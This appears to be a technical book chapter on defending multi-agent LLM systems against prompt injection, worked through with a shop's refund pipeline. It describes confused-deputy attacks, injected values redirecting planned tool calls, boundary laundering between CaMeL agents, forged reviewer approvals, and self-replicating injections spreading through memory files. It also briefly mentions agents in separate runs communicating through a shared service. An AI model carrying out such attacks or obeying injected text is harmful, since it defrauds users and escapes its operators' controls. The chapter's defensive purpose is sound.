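Norm Hardy named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

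The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but it became dangerous when Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission for another purpose. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which applied to which file. Hardy rejects having the compiler check file names, because some users have good reasons to write to other directories and programmers would have to add a check for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

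Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user who wants output in a particular file passes the compiler a capability for that file. Nobody can pass on a capability they don't have, so the compiler never has to check whether the user is allowed to write to the file.

When Refunds acts on Support's requests, it is in the same position as the compiler. An order number identifies an order but, like a file name in Hardy's story, doesn't show that the requester has any right to act on it. To fix this, ordinary code could match each incoming message to a logged-in customer and issue a token that covers only that customer's orders. The login matters because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. Support would attach the token to its request, and the enforcement point would refuse any order the token didn't cover. If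 Support were misled, it could no longer get refunds on other people's orders, though it could still request undeserved ones for the customer who wrote.

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) staged a confused deputy attack in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework where agents broadcast messages to each other. They installed a malicious search agent alongside an agent that controls a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the unlocking tool, but whenever the user searched for something, it asked the other agents to open the front door, and the lock agent did so. The lock agent accepted this request in plain English, whereas Tymshare's compiler accepted only a file name from its users. Instructions hidden in retrieved content could turn a harmless search agent into the same threat.

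### Authority that can only shrink

Tokens and tables work for four components with fixed jobs. Many agents also create helpers during a task and hand them part of the work, and the helpers may do the same. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) sets out a scheme for limiting authority along such a chain of helpers.

The chain starts with a person, p₀, who delegates to an agent p₁, which may delegate to p₂, and so on. Each has a scope

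S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of action types that it may not combine. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions survive only if they are in both scopes, while prohibitions add up. At each delegation, code outside the learned model combines the delegator's scope with the one that the new agent's role allows:

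S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Suppose Orders, which can read and change the order records and the courier's website, hands parcel tracking to a helper. The helper's role mistakenly lists the payment records as well as the courier's website, and it allows the helper to read data and send mail. The helper gets only the permissions that Orders and the role have in common, so it can read the courier's website and do nothing else. The mistake does no harm because Orders had no access to payment records to pass on.

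Each chain also has a budget that limits the depth of delegation, accumulated blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, and computing cost. These limits can fall along the chain but never rise, and whatever an agent has already used counts against the budget of any agent it delegates to. Otherwise, an agent that had used up its budget could start a helper with a fresh one.

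Muruaga uses these rules to prove that the damage within reach can't grow along the chain. The shop's engineers give every resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected and the difficulty of undoing the harm each count for 40% of the score, and the sensitivity of the data for 20%. What an agent can reach is then

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

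or, in words, the resources in its scope whose scores fit within its remaining budget. The theorem is that BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁) for every agent in the chain.

An agent can reach only resources that its delegator could also reach. Its permitted resources are a subset of its delegator's, because the scheme takes an intersection. Its ceiling is no higher than its delegator's and its recorded spending is no lower, so any resource that fits its remaining budget also fits its delegator's. The same argument applies at each further delegation.

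Muruaga's default lowers the ceiling by 30% at each delegation. In the paper's illustrative scores, a production database scores 0.88, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a shared team document 0.40. An agent with a ceiling of 1, none of it used, could reach all three if its scope allowed. Its helper would have a ceiling of 0.7 and could reach only the document. The theorem doesn't require this reduction. It still holds if every agent in a chain has the same scope and ceiling, in which case the damage within reach stays the same at every step.

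Strict narrowing also fits the shop poorly. Support can't pay, so if Refunds received its authority from Support, the intersection would leave Refunds unable to pay either. Giving Support permission to pay just so it could delegate that permission would undo the division. It would be better for ordinary code to hold the shop's full authority and delegate to Support and Refunds separately, so that Support's messages carry requests but no authority. But then the two components are on different branches, and the theorem compares an agent only with those above it in its own chain. It doesn't limit what Support can get Refunds to do or account for the damage that two branches could do together.

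### Forbidden combinations

The last part of the scope, X, covers actions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading private data and sending messages outside, which are two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Muruaga's remedy is to forbid doing both in the same session, in either order. Once an agent has read confidential material, for example, the enforcement point blocks anyone in that session from sending anything outside.

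A second theorem covers these bans. It assumes that for every outcome the shop wants to prevent, X contains at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires. Once the session's record contains one action of a pair, the enforcement point refuses the other, so the outcome can't happen. The theorem also requires that X stay fixed during the session and that the enforcement point handle requests one at a time. If it handled two agents' requests at once, each could pass the check before the record showed the other's action.

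An attacker may try to get around a forbidden pair by adding a step. For example, the attacker could have the agent read a document, copy it to another file, and then send that file to an internal recipient. Muruaga therefore also allows bans on longer ordered sequences.

The enforcement point also compares each action with a statement of the task, which someone has to set before the session starts. If the statement explicitly authorises both actions in a forbidden pair, the ban on that pair doesn't apply. This exception is hard to avoid, because some components exist to do what the ban forbids. The Notices component, for example, reads customers' addresses and sends mail outside. Its safety depends on the other limits in its row of the permission table, such as sending only to the address on file.

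### Inserting the attacker's call

Most tests of prompt injection combine whether the learned model obeys the attacker with whether anything stops it if it does. Muruaga isolates the second question by assuming that the learned model always obeys. This assumption is pessimistic but not absurd. In a public competition the paper cites, attackers got all 13 leading models to comply, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

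The main test used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, Muruaga's program inserted the tool call the attacker wanted. It did this for 609 combinations of a task and an attack, both with and without the scheme. Two further tests, run without a live agent, checked which attacks from the benchmarks InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) the rules would block.

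| Test | Attack | Success without the scheme | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Data theft, with one forbidden pair left out | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm by a single action | 100% | 60.4% |

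The forbidden pairs account for most of the zeros, but the list needs to be complete. In the InjecAgent results, leaving out one pair let almost two fifths of the data thefts through. Muruaga wrote separate action types and bans for each domain, with three to nine forbidden pairs in each. The zeros therefore show how well a good list can work, but they don't measure how likely the shop's own engineers are to write one.

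How tools are sorted into action types matters just as much. In ASB, 30% of the stealthy attacks got through because the test's classifier had labelled two tools for exporting data as "write" instead of "send outside". Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded in AgentDojo, 12 created calendar events during tasks that also called for writing, so the rules couldn't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's.

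The scheme also stopped some legitimate work. In a separate AgentDojo test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the enforcement point refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave those approvals. When approvals were refused, completion fell most for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The checks took under a millisecond.

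These tests leave a large gap for divided systems because AgentDojo's attacks target a single agent, so they barely test narrowing and inherited budgets. The evidence for those two features is the proof and 99 scripted chains of two to eight delegations. The program permitted or refused every chain as intended, which shows that it follows the rules but not that the rules suit real work. Muruaga also wrote the adaptive attacks on the scheme, and acknowledges that inserting one call after the first step doesn't represent an attacker who mixes good and bad calls over a long session.

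### What permissions can't refuse

The 60.4% of direct harm that remained consists of single actions within the agent's scope. If Refunds may pay refunds and an attacker persuades it to pay one, the action type is permitted and completes no forbidden pair, so only a check on the details of that refund could catch it.

Muruaga's scheme doesn't cover the parameters of a call. It can establish that Refunds may make payments, but not that $400 is the wrong amount for a $40 kettle. Ji and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this gap even when the order of actions is fixed. They tested CaMeL, a defence that plans an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone, so that text read later can't add new ones. In the test, a homeowner asked the agent to grant door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An injected line in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so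 the agent followed its plan but gave the attacker access.

An attack can also span several sessions. Muruaga's record of past actions resets each session, so an agent can read a confidential file in one session and send it out in another. Of the 24 adaptive attack variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome, only this one succeeded. To prevent it, the shop would have to track where data came from for as long as it keeps the data.

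*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that cover the parameters of each tool call as well as the choice of tool, so a rule could permit a refund only up to the price of the order. Any call that no rule permits is blocked. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task develops. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

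In the May 2026 version, Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion, as a careless user might, so these low rates depend mostly on how well the language model wrote the rules and less on the solver. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero, and only 6% of changes needed review. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task requires. They also tested it on a team with a coordinator and six specialists, but they applied one set of rules to the whole team, so the test provides little evidence about boundaries between components.

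Ji and colleagues' own defence, SEAgent, tracks how information flows instead of counting action types. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply regardless of what an individual agent decides. People, helped by a language model, label each tool, agent and database by sensitivity and trustworthiness, and SEAgent records what passes between them in a graph. A rule might block any sensitive action triggered by an untrusted agent, even through a trusted one, which would stop the search agent from getting the front door opened.

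SEAgent reduced successful attacks to zero on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The evidence on confused deputies comes only from a case study, because no large benchmark for them existed. Ji and colleagues left the labels and rules off when they tested how well teams of agents could still do their work, so SEAgent's effect on the performance of a divided system is unknown. SEAgent also permits any action that no rule forbids, so forgetting a rule is more dangerous than it would be in Progent.

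The shop couldn't adopt SEAgent's rules unchanged. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside content. Every refund a customer requests by email is such an action, so the rule would block honest refunds along with fraudulent ones. The shop has to let emailed requests lead to refunds and rely on narrower checks: the token for the customer's own orders, the price paid, and the $5,000 ceiling.

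## Limiting what components can pass to one another

The token, the price check and the ceiling limit the payments Refunds can make, but they don't limit what Support can write to it. Because Refunds, like Support, runs on a learned model, an attacker who gets a paragraph of text through Support may be able to mislead both, and would then have the permissions of both.

### One endpoint that accepts anything

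A reviewer who only counts a component's functions will miss how much other components can pass to it. Suppose Refunds offers a single function, which takes a piece of text. Support might use it to report that the customer with order 48213927 received a cracked kettle and wants $40 back. But the function also accepts whatever an attacker can get Support to copy into it, including instructions addressed to Refunds.

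Having Support summarise the mail first doesn't solve the problem. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warns that a sufficiently well-crafted injection can make one language model's output carry the same attack, or a modified version, to the next. Jing and colleagues likewise note that a message between agents can carry control as well as information. Ji and colleagues' smart-lock attack relied on such a message. Agents also forward, summarise and store what they receive, so one local failure can spread through the system.

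### An order number, a reason code and an amount

The shop's designers replace the text with three fields. Ordinary code in front of Refunds drops any message that doesn't fit.

| Field | Accepted values | Further check before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Eight digits | The customer's token covers this order |
| Reason code | Damaged, late, missing, wrong item, returned or cancelled | The order records don't contradict it |
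| Amount | A whole number of cents, up to $500 | No more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds |

The format allows about 3 × 10¹³ different messages, so each message can carry about 45 bits, or roughly six characters of text, which is too little for an instruction. An attacker could try to spread an instruction over many requests, but the learned model in Refunds would never receive the pieces together as long as it starts each request with a fresh context.

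Designers can easily let free text back in by accident. A seventh reason code called "other", with a box for comments, would undo the design, so unusual cases should go to a clerk. Replies should be restricted too, because payment records can contain references that customers typed. If Refunds quotes one in an error message, the customer's text reaches Support's learned model. Refunds should therefore answer only "paid", "refused" or "sent to a person".

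Evans's anticorruption layer is a natural place for this code, since it already translates between domain models at the edge of a bounded context. For example, it could turn the warehouse's "return" into the reason code "returned". But the pattern is meant to preserve meaning, so a programmer could follow it faithfully and still pass along the customer's full explanation as a note. For security, the layer has to discard everything that the three fields can't express. It also has to be ordinary code, because a learned model doing the translation would take the attacker's words as input. If Support and Refunds share one bounded context, they need no translation, but the shop still needs the filter.

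### False but well-formed requests

These checks establish that a message has the right form, but not that it is true. If Support has been misled and requests a $400 refund on a $40 kettle, the comparison with the payment records catches the error. If it requests a $40 refund on a kettle that arrived intact, every field is valid and Refunds may pay.

The designers can reduce this risk by having Support send only what Refunds can't look up. If most refunds are for the full price, Refunds can take the amount from the payment records, and Support needs to send an amount only for partial refunds.

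Some types also constrain much less than others. A web address can pass a format check and still carry stolen data, because an attacker can encode the data in the address. A valid email address can belong to the attacker.

### IsolateGPT and its successor

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an assistant around fixed message formats. It is meant for people who install apps from developers they can't fully trust. A ride-hailing app, for example, might try to make a rival's fares look higher. Each app runs in a "spoke", a separate process with its own language model instance and memory.

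Spokes can't contact each other directly. A spoke requests a function, such as fetching a file, from a central hub without learning which app will provide it. Ordinary code in the hub replies with the formats for the request and the answer, and drops any request that doesn't match. Code can check a date or a whole number, but the user has to approve exchanges that contain free text. To help the user decide, the hub works out from the user's original request which apps the task should involve, and warns the user when a spoke makes an unexpected request.

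In tests, IsolateGPT stopped apps from altering each other's behaviour or stealing each other's data, and it could do everything a similar assistant without isolation could. Isolation added less than 30% overhead for about three quarters of the queries. When an app reads malicious text, IsolateGPT is designed only to keep the damage from spreading to other apps, not to protect the app itself.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) later showed ways around it. The spokes exchanged messages in fixed formats, but text could still reach the hub by other routes. The hub's planner reads each app's description in plain language, so a malicious app could manipulate the plan through its description. Malicious output from an app could also disrupt or hijack the plan's execution.

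Their replacement, ACE, writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. It then matches the steps to installed apps, checks the complete plan against rules about where information may flow, and runs each app in isolation. ACE blocked all the attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark as well as the new ones. Li and colleagues also criticise IsolateGPT for asking users to approve so much that they tire of it.

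The shop's own team writes all four components, so malicious descriptions are a small risk. The risk grows if the shop adds a component from an outside supplier.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Some tasks need text that no list of codes can replace. For these, Willison proposed two learned models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes data between them.

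Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model requests that VAR2 be displayed. Throughout, the privileged model receives only the names, not the text. Willison allows one exception, which is that the privileged model may receive an answer from a fixed set of categories, such as the shop's reason code, because the controller can verify that the answer belongs to the set.

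Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model wastes the effort. An attacker can also trick users into copying dangerous text themselves.

The pattern has another flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified when they introduced CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. When the quarantined model extracts the address, an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan then runs as intended but, as with the false refund amount, uses a false value, so the document goes to the wrong person.

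CaMeL adds a check on the data. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any data. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Any value computed from an untrusted one inherits the untrusted value's label. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's, which are permissions to use a resource. Before each tool call, a function called a policy checks the labels and permits or refuses the call. In Bob's case, a policy could allow mail to known addresses and ask the user about any others.

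Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Ji and colleagues' door-access attack succeeded despite CaMeL.

Estimates of CaMeL's cost vary widely:

- With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence.
- *AttriGuard* (2026) measured average times on AgentDojo with two models. Tasks that took 11 and 14 seconds without a defence took 165 and 105 seconds with CaMeL.
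- In tests for *AgentSys* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks.

All three papers promote other defences, so they may not have set CaMeL up as carefully as its designers would. CaMeL is particularly sensitive to setup because its planner must write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any. If a tool's documentation doesn't describe its output precisely, the plan is likely to fail.

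*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one of several extensions of CaMeL, adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, CaMeL raised output tokens from about 13,000 to 456,000, although the paid models cost only $5.40 in total.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the plan reaches the tool call, so a long plan can use a lot of time and money before it fails. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by converting the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps it could take, and examining every path before anything runs. The shop could use this to require a check of the payment records before every payment. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it might run any number of times, so it may reject safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing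 Python with a language designed for security, since some of Python's features make this kind of analysis difficult.

CaMeL doesn't fit the shop's refunds directly, because it needs a trusted request to plan from, and the shop's requests arrive in customers' mail, which is untrusted. If the planner read that mail, an attacker could influence the plan. The programmers can write the plan themselves, since refunds always follow the same steps: extract the three fields from the mail, check them, and send them to Refunds. Support's learned model then has the role of CaMeL's quarantined model.

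### When protected agents pass text to each other

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that protecting each agent in a team with CaMeL does not make the team safe. The test team consisted of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no additional policies. The user asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A record in the database contained an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside address.

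The database agent and the orchestrator handled the record as data, so their plans didn't change. But the orchestrator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planner read the attacker's instruction as trusted text and added a step to email the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

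They also prove a general result about control-flow integrity, the property that only trusted information determines which tool calls a system can make. The proof covers teams in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools. It assumes that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools, and to put the result of one call into the next. If at least one tool returns untrusted data, there are two cases:

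- If the agent with that tool has a child, a user can ask it to read the data and put the result into an instruction to the child. The child then plans from untrusted text.
- If it has a parent, a user can ask the parent to get the data from the agent and put it into a further instruction to the same agent. That agent then plans from untrusted text.

Any team with two or more agents has at least one such pair, so the team lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it separately. The argument holds only if the receiving agent treats the message as an instruction, so it doesn't apply to an interface where ordinary software reads an order number, a code and an amount, then follows steps fixed by programmers.

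For teams that need free text, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which splits each message into an instruction that the child's planner can read and data that the planner can refer to by name but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it passes to the child.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents. Each percentage below is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

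| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent let through only about nine attacks across all five models, all of them cases of boundary laundering, so the measured benefit of multi-CaMeL over this setup is tiny. The demonstration and the proof are better reasons to adopt it, because an attacker who knows how the agents communicate would target this gap. No benchmark attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, but stronger attacks might.

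The loss in task completion was larger than the difference in security. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had committed to its steps before seeing the data. In some, an agent that couldn't find readings for the requested dates returned readings for nearby dates, and the parent continued its plan without detecting the substitution.

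The tests of Multi-CaMeL used no policies on data, so they don't cover attacks that supply a false address or amount. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the program takes. The interpreter can also mislabel a variable when an untrusted value decides whether that variable changes, because it can miss this indirect dependence. The design covers only teams of agents arranged as a tree, not agents that write to each other as peers or share a data store.

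The same separation would help Notices. If a reply has to quote the customer's complaint, Support can pass the quoted passage as sealed data and ordinary code can insert it into the template, so the learned model in Notices never needs to read it.

### Approval by another agent

Many designs have one agent review another's request. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reviewer fails. In the pipeline it studied, a Supervisor made of ordinary code passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information. A Validator then approves or rejects the task, and an Executor carries it out on a database of email records. The Researcher and the Validator both ran on Gemma 4. The test used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, run with three random seeds.

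They used two measures to separate a misled reviewer from actual harm:

Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks executed / all unsafe tasks

Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks under attack where the review failed / all unsafe tasks under attack

In the main attack, a script replaced the Validator and forged an approval for every task. Without further protection, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. Safin and colleagues then added an authorisation step in which the Executor required a signed, single-use token tied to the task and separately checked the action against a policy. The Unsafe Action Rate fell from 100% to zero. The Judgment Bypass Rate stayed at 100% by design, because the script never consulted the learned model, so this rate doesn't measure how easily an attacker could mislead a real reviewer.

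In a further test with one seed, Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the key that signs the tokens. Checking signatures alone then worked no better than no protection, whereas the policy alone stopped every unsafe action. A signature proves who issued an approval but not that the action is permissible. Signatures may still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the researchers didn't test this. In the shop, a valid signature from Support would show only that Support sent the request, so Refunds would still need its own rules.

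The result depends on the policy being right. One version copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks. The other was a list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, but the same group wrote it, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that the Executor reliably enforces a correct policy, but writing one for a real business would be harder.

Safin and colleagues also attacked the real Validator by placing a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator never approved an unsafe task, but the forgery led it to reject 49.1% of the safe ones. Adding a call to the same model to remove claims of prior approval cut this to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the authorisation step blocked them all. The forged claims were conspicuous, so subtler ones might lead the Validator to approve unsafe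 tasks more often. If the Researcher could report only in fixed fields, there would be no field for such a claim.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An injection can do more damage if it also makes each agent pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a team of six coding agents. One agent started with a text that gave it a belief and an urge to spread it, and it could only send direct messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Another language model rewrote the starting text over many generations, guided by how well each version spread. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

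Harmful beliefs generally spread less than harmless ones, but the models differed sharply. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted a belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Beliefs also spread poorly when the starting agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

In a separate experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so the instructions could survive only in files. Some instructions called for actions, such as deleting files or running an unknown installation script. Agents that had copied the text into the file containing their standing instructions infected their next partner in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it elsewhere. Sonnet 4.6 was again immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5. A model that resists one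 kind of message may therefore still pass on another.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions stopped almost all infections, even when they evolved new versions of the ideas to get past it. The same methods of spreading ideas also failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

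The most successful texts included an instruction to copy them word for word, because each paraphrase weakened them. Word-for-word copying needs a channel that carries free text. A self-copying instruction could still reach Support through a customer's mail, but it couldn't spread to Refunds, because Support can send Refunds only an order number, a code and an amount.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows that such instructions can spread even between assistants that exchange no messages. In the simulation, each person had an assistant with a private memory, and people shared ordinary documents for work or home life. One document contained an instruction to remember a goal and include it in future documents. Because paraphrasing could weaken the instruction, it also had assistants send each draft to the attacker's server, which restored the instruction's original wording.

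The researchers tuned the attack for each model and tried it in 36 new settings with 3 to 12 assistants. They also ran groups of 30 assistants, starting from three poisoned documents. All the assistants in a group used the same model.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs in which it passed through four assistants in turn | Assistants reached in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
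| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The more resistant models mainly made the attack more expensive to develop. Finding a version that worked on Luna took 4,002 trial jobs. A search against Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 because of the cost, when about a fifth of the attempts were reaching a second assistant. A longer search might also find a way past the warning that worked so well in *Mind Viruses*.

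There is little sign of harm outside the laboratory so far. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report on self-copying injections that emerged during adversarial training of the company's own models and affected only simulated tools. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at such injections on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

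Simple controls would have blocked the server-assisted attack. The software that ran the assistants let them contact any public server and didn't screen what they wrote to memory. A list of permitted destinations would have kept them from reaching the attacker's server. In a test, an off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The shop needs such controls as well as its three fields, because Support and Notices might both open the same folder of customers' attachments. Text in that folder never passes through the message filter.

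## Finding the memory, credentials and services that components share

The folder of customers' attachments is a route between Support and Notices that bypasses the message filter. A diagram of the system would probably not show this route, because designers draw the interfaces they planned, so a reviewer has to look for unplanned routes.

Saltzer and Schroeder, who stated the principle of least privilege, also stated the principle of least common mechanism in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their 1975 paper. Under this principle, designers should minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on. Every shared mechanism is "a potential information path between users", especially if it contains variables that they can change. A mechanism that serves everyone also has to be good enough for everyone, because a mistake in it can harm them all.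 Given the choice, Saltzer and Schroeder would put a new function in a library, where each user can replace it, rather than in the part of the operating system that all users share.

Their glossary defines complete isolation as separation that lets no information or control flow between compartments. The shop can't completely isolate Support from Refunds, because Support has to send requests to Refunds. It can find out which paths exist between compartments, keep the ones its work needs and close the rest.

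### Listing what each pair shares

The shop's four components form six pairs. For each pair, the reviewer checks whether the two components share any of nine items: credentials, databases, long-term memory, retrieval indexes (searchable collections of text from which a program picks passages for a prompt), prompt templates, caches, gateways, configuration and the model provider. When they share one, the reviewer asks who can write to it and who reads it.

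That makes 54 entries to check. Eight components would form 28 pairs and need 252 entries, so in a larger system it is quicker to list all the writers and readers of each item.

If Support can write something that Refunds reads, a path runs from Support to Refunds, however strict the message filter is. A path can also run through another component. For example, a note from Support might influence what Orders writes in the order records, which Refunds then reads. The reviewer should take the answers from database accounts, storage permissions and access logs, since the design document may omit these paths.

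Part of the shop's list might look like this:

| Shared item | Who can write to it | Who reads it | What the shop should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder of attachments | Customers, by sending mail | Support, Notices | Remove Notices' access |
| Notes about customers | Support, Orders | All four components | Give each component its own notes |
| Index of past cases | Support, when it closes a case | Support, Refunds | Remove Refunds' access |
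| Common opening of every prompt | Engineers | All four components | Release edits to one component at a time |
| File of refund limits | Engineers | The enforcement point | Check the file before using it |
| Gateway to tools and the learned model | Engineers | All four components | Use a separate identity for each component |
| Model provider | The provider | All four components | Decide what happens during an outage |

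A gateway is a program that all the components' outside calls pass through. It can make the permission table ineffective if it logs in to every tool with a single account, because the payment provider then can't distinguish Support from Refunds. A gateway may also store earlier permission decisions to save time. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about this, since a stored decision can be out of date. If an engineer withdraws Support's access to a tool at noon and the gateway keeps each decision for an hour, Support may still have access until one o'clock.

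In its report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI describes training and evaluation runs that it meant to keep separate but that shared a package service and a credential. Agents in different runs communicated through that service.

### Conversation history and long-term memory

A learned model normally retains nothing between calls, so the program around it resends the conversation so far with every call, including the customer's mail, tool results and the model's own replies. This conversation history usually lasts for one session. Refunds starts each request with a fresh context, but that precaution fails if the software passes it Support's whole history along with the three permitted fields, because the learned model in Refunds then receives the customer's mail.

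An agent with persistent memory writes notes to a file or database, and the program inserts them into later prompts. If several components had shared the memory where Microsoft's agent stored a customer's secret, all of them could have read it.

According to Jing and colleagues, research on attacks has shifted from studying bad messages to bad agents and then to bad shared state. They cite Trojan Hippo, a 2026 study of attacks through memory, as evidence that shared memory is a high-risk attack surface, because an attacker can plant text in it and use that text later to steal data or take control. They also warn that shared memory makes a system much harder to restore than a single agent.

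Suppose on Monday a misled Support writes a note that a customer is allowed refunds without returning anything. By Friday, Orders has cancelled a return because of the note, and Support has copied the claim into a summary of the customer's history. If an engineer then deletes Monday's note, the summary is still there and the return is still cancelled. To undo everything, the shop would need a record of who wrote each note, what it was based on, and which later notes and actions relied on it.

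Jing and colleagues suggest, from their reading of the literature, that partitioning memory may protect a system more durably than generic prompt filtering. They don't measure the difference, but partitioning fits the shop well. Refunds needs no long-term memory because the payment records already contain the facts. Support can keep separate notes for each customer, so that one customer's mail can't affect another's case.

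### The key-value cache

Reviewers may overlook the key-value cache because it is part of the system that runs the learned model. In each of its many layers, a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which tokens matter, then combines the corresponding values. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the server stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

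Servers often reuse this cache between requests. If thousands of prompts begin with the same instructions, the server can process that opening once, which saves time and money. But it also means that different users share the cache. A prompt whose opening is already cached gets a faster response, so a user who times responses can learn something about what other people have sent.

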